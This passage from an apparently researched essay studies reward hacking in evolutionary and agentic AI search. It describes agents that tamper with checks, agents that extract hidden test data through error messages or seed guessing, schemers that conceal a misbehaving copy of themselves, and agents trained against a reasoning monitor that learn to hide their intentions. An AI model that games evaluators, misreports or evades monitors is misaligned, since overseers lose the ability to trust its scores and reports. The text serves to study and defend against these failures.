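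In December 2025, Turner answered the objection that language models constantly exploit flaws in their rewards by distinguishing such exploits from attempts to get reward. A model that inserts expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but it may not care about the reward that follows. GenProg's empty list and the CoastRunners boat fit this description, since neither policy needed any representation of its score. The Darwin Gödel Machine's node 114 is harder to judge because a language model wrote the change that defeated the check, and we can't tell from the perfect score whether the model was aiming for it.

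Turner has withdrawn one argument from the 2022 essay, which relied on the assumption that a policy learns what reward is only after other motives have formed, as people do. But a language model has already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore think about reward while solving its first tasks, and success would then reinforce that thinking. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

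Critics of the essay think this leaves out the effect of imperfect rewards. Whenever the actions that earn the most reward differ from those that do the task, a policy that chooses actions for their expected reward will earn more than one that tries to do the task. That is a reason to expect training to move towards the reward-seeking policy, even if no theorem guarantees it. The coding example supports this argument in the case of the obedient agent. But it doesn't refute the point about red objects, since the habit-driven agent also earned full marks.

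### Selection between whole policies

Turner's robot can protect its motives because it controls its own experience. If it never presses the button, the update formula never includes the reward for pressing it. Selection between whole policies removes this protection. Suppose 1% of a population presses the button and scores 10, and the rest refuse and score 8. If each policy is copied exactly, in proportion to its score, the button-pressers make up more than half the population after 21 generations, even though no refuser's motives have changed.

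When training copies whole policies, a policy with foresight and almost any lasting aim has a reason to pursue a high score. Suppose a policy wants as many raspberries as possible to be eaten. It should score as high as it can on every task, because its copies will have the same aim. If training instead adjusts the policy's own motives after each success, the policy should avoid rewards for anything else, since these might make it care less about raspberries.

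Part of Turner's argument applies much less to evolutionary training than to policy gradients, but the part about identifying motives still applies in full. A policy that presses the reward button may want reward, or it may press any button within reach, and copying whole policies preserves either motive equally well. Selection also needs a suitable variant to exist. A commenter on Turner's essay pointed out that a wolf with a sniper rifle would be very fit, but no sequence of mutations leads to one. A random change to a lander program is similarly unlikely to produce an understanding of evaluators. A language model that writes new agents might produce a score-seeker far more easily, because it already has the concept of an evaluator.

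Several methods fall between the two cases. In population-based training, an agent that avoids some reward may keep its motives for a while before a higher scorer's weights replace its own. In evolution strategies, the central policy can't keep a behaviour out of training just by avoiding it, because a perturbed copy may try it.

### Policies that fall short of their objective

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) questions an assumption that both sides might seem to share, that training produces a model which satisfies its training objective. The paper calls this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. Let L(f) be the expected loss of model f over all the situations it will face. The assumption is that the trained model f̂ minimises L over all possible models. If f* is a model that does minimise L, the excess loss L(f̂) − L(f*) has three parts.

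$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*)=\text{approximation}+\text{estimation}+\text{optimization error}$$

For an evolved lander program, approximation error arises if no program of the permitted kind can express the best way to fly. Estimation error arises because the evaluator scores programs on ten test episodes instead of every possible landing. Optimization error arises because the search stops before it finds the program with the best training score.

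Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all of them are zero. But the optimization error can be negative, because a search that stops early may produce a program that does better on new cases than the one with the best training score. The conclusion still stands, since the errors would have to cancel exactly for the assumption to hold.

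This result is about performance, and we can infer little about motives from it. A policy can aim only at the maximum score and still fall short, just as a chess player can lose while trying to win. A policy could also satisfy its objective perfectly out of habit. The result does weaken arguments that assume training reaches the fittest possible behaviour. Redwood Research claims only that the motives in its three groups are approximately the fittest, and concedes that nobody knows how close training will come.

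Estimation error bears more directly on motives. Maier and colleagues argue that vastly more models fit the training sample than are optimal in the wider world. In the five-by-five grid, for example, a route through nine cells from one corner to the other depends on only eight instructions, because either move from the last cell leaves the grid. The other 17 instructions can take either value, so about 131,000 policies follow the same route and earn the same score. If the agent started elsewhere, many of these policies would take different routes.

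Maier and colleagues still expect strong optimisation to end in a loss of control over general-purpose AI systems. They reason that preserving itself and acquiring resources would help a system achieve almost any goal, so optimisation will favour these behaviours. They recommend limiting optimisation because nobody can tell in advance where it becomes harmful. But their prediction requires policies that plan ahead for some goal. The failure of the assumption doesn't show that training produces such policies, because a kludge also falls short of its objective.

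### The analogy with human evolution

Human evolution is the best-known case of a selection process that produced creatures with motives. Natural selection favours genes that leave many copies, through an individual's own children and those of relatives, but few people try to maximise the number of copies their genes leave. Many use contraception, and hardly any men try to father hundreds of children through sperm banks, though a man could do so with little effort. So selecting for X does not always produce creatures that aim at X.

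The analogy with natural selection is often used to make a stronger claim, that AI systems will abandon what their trainers selected for as soon as they become capable enough. Kaj Sotala disputes this version, arguing that natural selection never had one constant target. Dark peppered moths spread in England when soot blackened the cities, and light ones returned when the air became cleaner. Some bacteria gain from producing a toxin and its antidote while rivals are vulnerable. Once every survivor has the antidote, the toxin wastes energy, and bacteria that stop making it do better. "Fitness" is a name for whatever happened to succeed in each case, so it isn't surprising that people don't aim at it.

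Sotala adds that people still largely want what selection favoured, including sex, food, status and children. Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any, so a large majority either had or wanted them. Contraception also has older counterparts, since some societies limited family size by infanticide or neglect. Critics answer that these are poor substitutes for contraception, given the dangers and burdens of pregnancy, and Sotala agrees that they aren't equivalent. A trainer, unlike nature, can keep the criterion constant. Sotala concludes that an AI system trained consistently to care about human values might keep doing so more reliably than people pursue what evolution favoured.

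A fixed evaluator is the constant criterion that Sotala describes, but the traits that selection favours can still change as the population changes, as they did in the earlier example of three policies. A fixed evaluator can also preserve a coincidence that a changing one would break, such as a landing pad that is always at the centre of the map.

Sotala's conclusion also depends on the score measuring the right thing. Constant selection for passing tests may produce a lasting tendency to pass them, whether honestly or by cheating.

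The analogy with human evolution is also weaker because a language model already has a concept of reward. Early humans had no concept of genes, so no mutation could easily have made them want more copies of theirs. The human case shows that selected creatures need not pursue fitness, but it therefore gives little guidance on how often a language model under selection would. It also shows that a single history of selection can produce a variety of motives. For example, some people are much more curious or status-seeking than others, which leads to very different lives in modern conditions.

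### Observations that would separate the motives

To tell two motives apart, an observer needs a situation in which they lead to different actions. Bayes' rule shows why training scores don't provide one. For two motives A and B,

$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{scores})}{P(B\mid\text{scores})}=\frac{P(\text{scores}\mid A)}{P(\text{scores}\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If two motives would produce the same scores, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between the motives don't change. A longer training record of the same kind doesn't change them either, because it only multiplies them by 1 again.

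Turner suggests offering a policy a direct choice between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without reward. Turner would count the policy as a reward optimiser if it took the reward more than 70% of the time across varied contexts and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. The behaviour would have to come from ordinary training, without instructions to maximise reward.

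Redwood Research describes a related experiment called an honest test. Developers truthfully offer an AI system full control over its own weights and training inside an isolated container, then watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The system will probably realise that doing so could prevent its deployment. That wouldn't matter to a system that seeks reward on the current episode, but it would to an influence-seeker or a schemer.

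The table compares what idealised versions of the motives would do in this test and two other situations.

| Situation | Reward-seeker | Influence-seeker | Schemer | Kludge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest test | Takes the reward | Declines | Declines | Unclear |
| A faulty test unlike any in training | Looks for a new exploit | Does so if it helps selection | Does so if it helps selection | Probably misses the exploit |
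| Monitoring a misbehaving copy of itself | Reports it, if this earns reward | May conceal it, to avoid removal | Likely to conceal it | Depends on its habits |

Each of these tests can mislead. A reward-seeker may not believe the offer, since developers could easily interrupt the test and train against whatever it did. It may also report a misbehaving copy only when it expects the developers to recognise the misbehaviour. A system that had learned to follow instructions literally might accept control of its reward because it interpreted the offer as a request.

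Concealment is particularly hard to interpret because influence-seekers and schemers can behave alike as long as they need to be selected. They differ mainly in how far ahead they look. An influence-seeker typically cares about remaining in use during the period when developers might replace it, while a schemer wants power that lasts for decades. An experiment to tell them apart would have to convince the system that its position was secure, which is hard to do.

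Ordinary behaviour in deployment may not reveal which motives a policy has. Redwood Research distinguishes reward-seekers that always act as if they might be in training from those that stop doing so when they think they are not. The first kind could work normally for years, while the second would then act on its other motives, which might be better or worse than reward-seeking. Real policies will probably have mixtures of motives, which makes any single result harder to interpret.

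A system's written reasoning can help identify its motives, but it has to be interpreted carefully. If a model writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X", it may be pursuing reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in its training text.

The raspberry example suggests another experiment for systems that both update each policy's weights and select between policies. Developers could tell the policy which episodes will adjust its weights and which will only determine how many copies it leaves. A policy that wanted to protect its current motives would try harder in the second kind. Developers would learn less from equal effort in both, because the policy might not have that aim, or might not understand or believe the labels.

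These observations are useful only as long as they don't influence selection. Suppose a population contains 60 reward-seekers, 30 kludges and 10 influence-seekers, and the designer discards every policy that takes the reward in an honest test. If the test is believable and only the reward-seekers take the reward, the influence-seekers go from 10% of the population to 25%. Repeating the test wouldn't help the designer tell the survivors apart, because all of them decline the reward.

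## Detecting and limiting exploits while the evaluator stays fixed

A performance score, like the honest test, becomes less informative once the designer uses it to select policies. Held-out evaluation avoids this by scoring policies on cases or criteria not used to select them.

### Separate cases for variation, selection and testing

An evolutionary run can use test cases to guide the writing of new variants (through logs, error messages or practice runs), to score variants and decide which to keep, and to measure the finished policy. If the same cases serve all three purposes, a good final score may show only that the policy does well on those cases.

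*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evolves programs with language-model agents, which can experiment on a program before submitting it for a score. In one task, the program must pack items into bins as they arrive, using as few bins as possible. The agents knew the distribution of item sizes but couldn't see the 100 sequences used for scoring. One agent generated its own sequences and used them to develop a new packing rule. On several sets of these sequences, the rule cut the excess over a theoretical minimum number of bins from 6.3–6.6% to 5.4–5.7%. The improvement carried over to the hidden sequences, where the excess fell from 6.55% to 5.39%.

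In a second task, programs scheduled jobs on ten machines, and the score measured how late the jobs finished compared with a standard rule. Each run scored 90 candidates, and the researchers then tested the winners on new streams of jobs. With three language models, average lateness was 0.840, 0.847 and 0.820 times the standard rule's on the jobs used for selection, and 0.846, 0.863 and 0.841 times on the new ones. The gap is small, probably because each score came from 50 simulations of 2,000 jobs, so chance had little effect on the scores.

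The new streams came from the same five scenarios as the old ones, so they didn't test how the programs would do in a different kind of workshop. Testing that requires cases from a shifted distribution.

| Comparison | What a large drop suggests |
|---|---|
| From selection cases to new cases of the same kind | A lucky winner, or a policy fitted to particular cases |
| From new cases of the same kind to shifted cases | A policy that relies on something true of every original case, such as a landing pad at the centre |
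| From the original scoring rule to a separate criterion | A wrong measure, a bug or a misled evaluator |

A drop can also mean that the second set is harder, which the designer can check by scoring the starting program on both sets.

New cases can't reveal an exploit that works on every case. GenProg's evolved sorting program, which always returned an empty list, would pass any test that checks only the order of the output, however many new lists the designer tried. The designer also needs a held-out criterion, such as counting the items in the output or reading the program.

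### Consulting a held-out set repeatedly

Suppose a designer runs a lander search 20 times with different settings and keeps the run whose winner scores highest on 100 held-out episodes. The held-out episodes are then part of selection, so the winner's curse applies to them too. If single episodes have a standard deviation of 95 points, a 100-episode average has a standard error of 9.5. Even if all 20 winners are equally good, the highest average will be about 18 points above that winner's long-run average.

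If a designer picks the best of k equally good policies, and the errors are normal with standard error s, the expected overstatement is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

This bound grows slowly with k, so checking the held-out score a few times does little harm. But k counts every policy that the results could have led to, which can far exceed the number of checks. A designer who checks the score ten times during a run, and each time either continues or changes something, could end with any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. The bound is then 3.7 standard errors, or 35 points in the lander example.

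The simplest protection is a held-out set that nobody uses until the final policy has been chosen. In *EliteTable*, for instance, Farmer ran the 100 held-out episodes only after each search had ended.

### Showing or hiding the evaluator's code

Systems that use coding agents can also leak test cases if an agent can read the evaluator's source code. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, tested the effect of this access on CORAL with one coding agent, CORAL with four, and their own system, EvoTrias. In one setting, the agents could read the evaluator's code, and the prompts pointed them to it. In the other, the prompts forbade reading it, and the software blocked attempts.

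The task was to write a program that filters noise out of a signal. The evaluator scored each program on five fixed signals, one from each of five families, such as a rising tone or a series of steps. The researchers then tested the final programs on 25 new signals from the same families, and on 20 shifted signals that included five new families and other kinds of noise. The table shows how average scores changed when the evaluator was visible instead of hidden, with three runs per setting.

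| System | Original signals | New signals, same families | Shifted signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | 0.664 → 0.793 | 0.646 → 0.750 | 0.639 → 0.705 |
| CORAL, four agents | 0.708 → 0.789 | 0.716 → 0.756 | 0.731 → 0.711 |
| EvoTrias | 0.733 → 0.803 | 0.732 → 0.745 | 0.741 → 0.721 |

Seeing the evaluator's code raised the original score by 0.093 on average, but raised the score on shifted signals by only 0.009. On shifted signals, CORAL with one agent kept a gain of 0.066, while the other two systems lost 0.020. The code contains the test cases, but it also shows what the task is and how it is scored, which can lead to better programs. CORAL with one agent had the lowest scores when the evaluator was hidden, so it may have had the most to learn from the code.

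The losses of 0.020 could easily be chance. Ai and colleagues report no spread for this experiment, but elsewhere two sets of three EvoTrias runs with apparently identical settings and a hidden evaluator averaged 0.733 and 0.760 on the original signals. The gap between original and shifted signals is firmer evidence. All three systems scored 0.08 to 0.09 lower on the shifted signals when the code was visible, but when it was hidden, one scored 0.025 lower and the other two scored slightly higher.

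One program from a CORAL run with a visible evaluator identified each signal's family and applied a filter tuned for it. According to a comment in the code, the tuning used the evaluator's fixed random seeds. The program scored 0.809 on the original signals and 0.688 on the shifted ones. An EvoTrias program written without access to the evaluator estimated the noise level from each signal and scored 0.719 on the original signals and 0.730 on the shifted ones.

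The CORAL program also copied the last input value into its last output value, which cancelled one of the penalties in the score. This trick works on any signal, and all three test sets used the same scoring rule, so comparing scores across them could not reveal it.

Revealing the evaluator's code changed scores by less than 1% on circle packing, where programs arrange 26 circles in a square. The evaluator scores one specified arrangement, so there are no other cases on which a program could do worse.

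Hiding the checking code doesn't stop a variant from changing the files that its score depends on, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's node 114 defeated checks it had never seen. In a separate experiment on Google's OR-Tools, an optimisation library of about 680,000 lines, Ai and colleagues let variants edit only four files. The evaluator applied each variant's changes to a fresh copy of the library, which prevents them from affecting the next variant. A variant could still tamper during its own evaluation, though, unless the scoring files are also out of its reach.

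### An audit of 90 runs

Peng's group checked afterwards whether their agents had tried to get around the rules. The candidate programs had run as ordinary processes, without an operating-system sandbox to restrict which files they could open. The group searched the recorded code, outputs and model reasoning for signs of file access, references to the host computer and attempts to print computed values, then read every flagged item by hand. The audit covered all 90 reported runs on bin packing and scheduling, plus 13 attempts that had failed for technical reasons.

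No run obtained the hidden test cases, though there were opportunities. Of the 131 failed evaluations, 120 returned an error message containing the evaluator's location on disk, but no program used that location.

A few agents tried other routes. In three analyses, agents tried to reconstruct the hidden cases, for example by trying one random seed after another. One agent claimed to have found the right seed, but only 1.1% of its item sizes matched, and guessing among the 81 possible sizes would match about 1.2%. In two other runs, agents made their programs fail on purpose so that the error message would carry results back to them. Neither program obtained any hidden data, but one simulated about 150 packing rules on invented data and returned a ranking. That agent had found a way to run experiments in a version of the system that was supposed to prevent them.

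If every run had the same independent chance of success, no successes in 90 runs would rule out a rate above 3.3% with 95% confidence. But only 30 of the runs used the full AgenticEvolve system, and the limit for those alone is 9.5%. The models were also small and inexpensive.

The same kind of leak did cause trouble in another experiment from the paper, where programs had to discover equations from data. In one version, the agents were not allowed to see the data, but an error message revealed the evaluator's location. Later programs searched the directory, loaded the data file and returned fitted values in further error messages. The answer then spread to the other two subpopulations. The researchers replaced that version's runs and limited error feedback to a one-line summary. In the new runs, 14 submissions still tried to extract values, but all failed.

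An audit after the run can lead researchers to discard or repeat a result, as it did here, but by then selection has already acted on the scores. The audit also can't detect anything missing from the records.

### A second agent as reviewer

Reviewing candidates during the run can keep exploits from being passed on to later candidates. Vesper, the system presented in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), has a reviewer that reads each program after the evaluator has scored it. A program can't become a parent if the reviewer judges that it exploits the evaluation instead of solving the problem. AlphaEvolve's critique agent, by contrast, examines an experiment's setup before the run.

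The test task was again circle packing, with the sum of the 26 radii as the score. The best valid programs reached about 2.636. When the model GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs and nobody reviewed them, the highest recorded score was above 10 billion. No valid packing comes close to that. The circles can't cover more than the square's area of 1, so the sum of πr² is at most 1, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

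$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i\le\sqrt{26\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2}\le\sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}}\approx 2.88$$

With the reviewer switched on, the highest recorded scores were 2.631 and 2.636. The reviewer flagged 7.8% of programs in one setting and 16.6% in another, where the agents could also query a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none of the programs written by a cheaper model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, which also produced no impossible scores in runs without the reviewer. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, but they compared only two models, with two runs per setting.

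They did not measure the reviewer's accuracy. It evidently caught every program with an impossible score, since none remained among the recorded results. But it may have missed exploits with ordinary scores, and it may have flagged some valid programs. The reviewer always ran on the cheaper model, so it was checking programs written by a more capable one.

It is also unclear whether review improved the search. The paper claims that review helped GPT-5.2-Codex, but its table shows a tie at 2.63599 in one setting and a lower score with review in the other (2.63110, against 2.63599). With the cheaper model, scores were lower with review in both settings. Review uses part of the token budget. The unreviewed runs probably survived their exploits because Vesper draws parents from the bottom 80% of programs 30% of the time, so valid programs could still be chosen. The researchers could also discard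 every score above 3 afterwards, which is only possible when a task has a known limit.

A designer can measure a reviewer's accuracy by planting exploits and counting how many it catches. If it catches 45 out of 50, its true rate for exploits of that kind is probably between 78% and 97%. But a designer can only plant exploits that somebody has already thought of, and the reviewer may do much worse on new kinds.

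### How filtering can fail

Even an accurate reviewer may only delay an exploit. Suppose 10% of variants are exploits and the reviewer catches nine in ten, without flagging any honest variants. Out of every 100 variants, one exploit and 90 honest variants remain. If the missed exploits are copied three times as fast and stay undetected, the odds of exploits against honest variants after t generations are

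$$\text{odds}_t=\frac{1}{90}\times 3^{t}$$

| Generation | Odds | Exploits' share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 90 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 to 90 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 to 90 | 9% |
| 3 | 27 to 90 | 23% |
| 4 | 81 to 90 | 47% |
| 5 | 243 to 90 | 73% |

Without the reviewer, the exploits would have started at odds of 10 to 90 and reached 73% only about two generations sooner. A reviewer that caught 99 in 100 exploits would delay that point by another two generations. Better accuracy reduces the exploits' odds only once, at the start, while their faster copying multiplies those odds in every generation.

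The calculation assumes that the exploits keep their threefold advantage, that copying is exact, and that the population is large. In a population of 91 with one missed exploit, that exploit has a 5% chance of leaving no copies in the first generation. The most important assumption is that an exploit stays undetected once the reviewer has missed it.

If the reviewer re-examines every variant each generation, and its mistakes are independent, it removes 90% of the remaining exploits each time. The odds that a variant is an exploit are then multiplied by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 per generation, and the exploits die out. In general, if exploits are copied r times as fast as other variants, independent re-review reduces their share when its catch rate exceeds 1 − 1/r. For r = 3, the reviewer has to catch just over two thirds of them.

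The reviewer's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, if the same model reads nearly the same code each time. Suppose one in ten of the missed exploits is a kind the reviewer can never recognise. These start at odds of 1 to 900, and re-review doesn't remove them. They make up 21% of the population after five generations and 71% after seven. Using a different model for re-review, or showing the reviewer the program's behaviour as well as its code, might make the mistakes less correlated.

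Human inspection helps for the same reason, provided people recognise exploits that the model misses. If a person examines three variants at random after five generations, there is a 98% chance that at least one is an exploit, compared with 9% after the first generation. Someone who examines the highest scorers instead can find the exploit sooner. Under score-proportional selection, a variant copied three times as fast must score three times as high, so the exploit is at the top from the start. Once someone finds it, they can use records of descent to remove the whole family.

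### Several objectives

Another approach is to require a policy to do well on several measures, so that an exploit that raises one at the expense of another may gain nothing. A weighted sum of the measures gives little protection, because a large enough gain on one can offset any loss on the others.

Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, used a different rule to evolve "harnesses", the prompts, tools and control code that surround a language model. The harnesses had to write code that passes functional tests and withstands a known attack. For harness H, let f_j(H) be its pass rate on measure j and z_j the best rate seen so far on that measure. The rule prefers harnesses with a low value of

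$$g(H)=\max_j\ \lambda_j\,\lvert z_j-f_j(H)\rvert$$

The weights λ_j set the importance of each measure. Suppose the best rates so far are 90% for function and 80% for security, and both weights are one half. A harness with rates of 90% and 50% falls 30 points short on security, so g = 15. One with 68% on both has its largest shortfall in function, 22 points, so g = 11 and it ranks higher, although its average is lower. The system uses several sets of weights at once and keeps the best harness for each, so it doesn't depend on a single balance between the measures.

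This rule is safer when the measures have an upper limit, as pass rates do. Without a limit, an exploit that scored 1,000 on function would raise z for that measure to 1,000. Every honest harness would then have a huge shortfall, and the exploit could win even with no security.

Yu and colleagues selected harnesses on 30 tasks from the SecRepoBench benchmark and tested the chosen one on two further sets of 30, one with similar tasks and one with unfamiliar types of crash. The chosen harness produced code that was both functional and secure on 76.7% of the tasks used for selection, 86.7% of the similar ones and 66.7% of the unfamiliar ones. The original harness scored 46.7%, 50.0% and 36.7%, at least 30 points lower on every set.

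Methods that did less to balance the two measures did worse on new tasks. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that combined both measures into one reward raised security by 20 points on the search tasks but did not improve it on new ones. Harmony Harness raised security by 36.6 points on the search tasks and 20 points on the new ones. In another comparison, a harness was evolved to raise its search score by rewriting it as a single block. It averaged 35.0% on the two held-out sets, below the original harness's 43.3%.

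The selection rule explains only part of the result. On the search tasks, replacing it with a weighted sum and leaving the rest of the system unchanged gave 70.0%, two tasks out of 30 behind the full system. The rule without the system's other two components reached 63.3%. Function and security also conflicted little in these tasks, and on the search tasks a single harness in the last generation was best on both.

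A hard constraint, which rejects any harness variant below a threshold, raised security by only 3.3 points over the original. Once a variant passes, the rule does not reward further improvement.

Several measures can also fail together. Yu and colleagues describe a result of 100/100/100 as reward hacking. They conclude that any selection rule based only on training feedback, including their own, is exploitable, and they call for checks on held-out tasks. Their system also checks that every named test in the parent still exists in the child, because a harness contains its own self-tests and the easiest way to pass a failing one is to delete it.

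### Selecting on one case at a time

Lexicase selection treats every test case as a separate objective. To choose a parent, the program shuffles the cases and keeps only the variants that do best on the first one. If several remain, it keeps the best of those on the second case, and so on until one is left or the cases run out. It shuffles again for the next parent.

Suppose the evaluator has five cases, one of which has a bug. An honest policy scores 80 on every case, while an exploit scores 1,000 on the faulty case and 0 on the others, for an average of 200. If each starts with half of the population, selection in proportion to average score gives the exploit 71% of the next generation and 86% of the one after. Lexicase selection picks the exploit only when the faulty case comes first in the random order, which happens one time in five, so the exploit's expected share is 20% in every generation,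 however many copies it already has.

Lexicase selection limits this exploit but doesn't remove it. A designer who then deploys the policy with the highest average score will still choose the exploit. Lexicase selection offers no protection against an exploit that works on every case, such as the empty list, because that exploit wins whichever case comes first. It can also reject a good all-round policy that is never the best on any single case.

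### New cases in every generation

A fixed evaluator can also draw new test cases in each generation, so that a policy that does well only on particular cases loses its advantage. All variants in a generation should face the same new cases, since otherwise some will score higher because they were given easier ones. Any policy that survives from the previous generation also needs to be scored again on the new cases.

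Drawing new episodes each generation can help with rare problems, such as a landing pad that is off-centre in one episode out of a hundred. Ten fixed episodes would probably include no such case, but ten new episodes in each of 50 generations have a 99% chance of including at least one, and will include five on average. If controllers that steer for the centre lose 100 points in such an episode, their ten-episode average falls by 10 points in a generation that includes one.

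Whether that is enough depends on the selection rule. If the controllers otherwise average 200 points, score-proportional selection gives those that steer for the pad about 5% more copies in each such generation. Five of these generations raise their share from 50% to only 56%. Truncation selection that keeps the top half would eliminate the centre-seekers in the first such generation, if the controllers are otherwise equal and half of them steer for the pad.

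New cases from the same distribution don't expose a policy that has been fitted to that distribution. The CORAL program tuned to five signal families lost 0.025 on new signals from those families and a further 0.096 on shifted signals. About four fifths of its drop would have gone unnoticed if the designer had tested only new signals from the original families. Charles Ofria's digital organisms showed the same limit when they evolved random behaviour that random test inputs couldn't reliably detect.

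### Stopping early

A designer can also limit the damage by stopping selection sooner. The overoptimization curve of Gao and colleagues shows that this may give up little true value. If true value peaks at distance d* in best-of-n sampling, rearranging their formula gives the share of the maximum gain reached at any distance d.

$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^*)}=1-\left(1-\frac{d}{d^*}\right)^2$$

Stopping at either half or 1.5 times the best distance still gives 75% of the maximum gain. In best-of-n sampling with a peak at n = 1,000, these distances correspond to choosing the best of about 11 answers and about 1.6 million answers, respectively. The curve describes language-model answers, and other evaluators may have a sharper peak, especially if they contain a bug.

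Nobody knows where the peak is without some measure of true value. The usual rule is to stop when the score on held-out cases no longer improves. This can detect a policy that has started to fit particular cases, but not an exploit that also works on the held-out ones. Chance also makes it harder to decide when to stop. The drops in held-out score during Farmer's LunarLander searches were temporary, so a designer who stopped at the first one could have missed much of the improvement.

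Early stopping also works poorly when exploits are common. Vesper with GPT-5.2-Codex matched AlphaEvolve's circle-packing result after using about a tenth of its token budget, and the rest of the run brought almost no further gain. But in the setting with review and without the database, a tenth of the budget is enough to generate about 33 programs. If the reviewer's flags were correct and exploits appeared at a steady 7.8%, the expected number of exploits among those programs would be two or three, with only a 7% chance of none.

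## Changing the evaluator during training

Reviewers, held-out cases and early stopping all leave the scoring rule unchanged. But a fixed evaluator becomes less reliable as selection produces policies unlike its training examples. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift as a key trigger of reward hacking.

In one run from *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), an AI writer produced research papers and a frozen AI reviewer accepted or rejected them. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, although it matched the human decision on only 78% of human-written papers. When a reviewer accepts every paper, its decisions no longer provide a basis for selecting one writer over another.

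One response is to retrain the evaluator on newer outputs. According to the survey, Wolf and others found that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slowed overoptimization, but that the benefit shrank with each round. Another response is co-evolution, in which the training program varies and selects the evaluators as well as the policies.

### Hillis's sorting networks

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two positions if they are in the wrong order. With three numbers, comparing positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 sorts four of the six possible orders. It fails when the smallest number starts in last place, because that number can move up only one place. Comparing positions 1 and 2 again fixes this.

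In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) tried to evolve networks that sort sixteen numbers with as few comparisons as possible. At first, a network's score was the share of test lists it sorted correctly. The networks soon sorted nearly all of them, so most lists no longer distinguished one network from another, and the networks stopped improving. For instance, a network that fails on one list in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of correctly sorting all of 100 random lists.

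Hillis then added a population of test lists, which he called parasites. *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces* explains that, in algorithms of this kind, a solution's score rises with the number of test cases it solves, and a test case's score rises with the number of solutions that fail on it. Lists that expose a common fault therefore spread, and networks with that fault lose their advantage. *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning* (Williams, 2004) describes the tests as evolving to exploit specific weaknesses in the solutions.

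Without parasites, Hillis's best network used 65 comparisons. With them, it used 61, one more than the best network then known.

A co-evolved score depends on the current opponents, so a sorting network that passes 90% of its tests in generation 100 may be much better than one that passed 90% in generation 10, or no better. Sorting networks also have an absolute check, because a network that correctly sorts all 65,536 lists of sixteen zeros and ones will sort any list of sixteen numbers. Few tasks that need a learned judge have a check like this.

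### Cycling, disengagement and shared errors

Co-evolving populations can go round in circles. Suppose some lander controllers cope only with wind from the left and the others only with wind from the right, and each test uses one of the two winds. A controller's score is the share of tests it passes, and a test's score is the share of controllers it defeats. Let P be the odds that a controller is of the left-wind kind, and Q the odds that a test is. If both populations copy their members in proportion to score, the odds in the next generation are

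$$P'=PQ,\qquad Q'=\frac{Q}{P}$$

| Generation | Left-wind controllers | Left-wind tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 6% | 50% |
| 6 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 50% |

After eight generations, the populations have gone through a full cycle and no controller flies any better than before. The swings also grow, so in a finite population one kind would soon die out. If mutation produced a controller that coped with both winds, it would pass every test and take over. Keeping some old tests in use breaks the cycle, because a controller then can't get a full score by doing well only on the tests that are currently common.

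Pagie and Mitchell present evidence of a related cost. When one population exploits the other, the high-quality strategies that result can be less general.

Disengagement occurs when one side wins so completely that the scores carry no information. If every test defeats every controller, all controllers score zero and selection can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. A designer can reduce this risk by giving the highest score to tests that defeat many policies but not all. If a test defeats a share x of the policies, its score could be

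$$f(x)=\frac{2x}{v}-\left(\frac{x}{v}\right)^2$$

A test's score is highest when x equals v. With v = 0.75, a test that defeats three quarters of the policies scores 1, while one that defeats them all scores 0.89. This gives an advantage to tests that let some policies through, if such tests exist.

In Hillis's experiment, a test gained fitness only when networks failed it. Policies and learned judges don't always compete this way, and they can settle on a shared error. Suppose a writer and a judge come from the same language model, and both treat confident wording as a sign of a correct answer. Selection makes the writer's wording more confident. If the judge is then trained on answers it has accepted, that training reinforces its mistake.

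In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn that adapting a policy and its evaluator together often stabilises the evaluator's blind spots instead of removing them. Without an outside reference, they argue, the process can collapse into shortcuts that suit both. They cite URPO, which trains one model both to answer and to rate answers. The model's self-generated ratings often failed to produce a reliable judge, and human preference data remained necessary. This supports the warning, although the "often" in that warning is a reading of the literature and not a measured rate.

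Changing an evaluator to catch an exploit can also select for a better-hidden version of it. The survey describes an experiment by Baker and others in which a second model monitored the written reasoning of coding agents. The monitor detected reward hacking better than checking actions alone did. But when training rewarded agents for satisfying the monitor, they kept cheating and learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions.

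Wang and colleagues suggest anchoring the evaluator to human preferences or training it as an opponent that learns from the policy's exploits. The second option restores the competition in Hillis's experiment, though presumably also the risks of cycling and disengagement. An opponent also needs a reliable way to recognise an exploit, which Eicher's changing test lacked, and that test lowered true value.

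### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its judges

The Red Queen Gödel Machine uses human or objective labels as its outside reference. It is named after the biological hypothesis that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors evolve too. Its search method comes from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but each entry in the archive is now a code workspace containing an agent that does the task, a judge of such work, and a "meta-agent" that edits the workspace to create variants.

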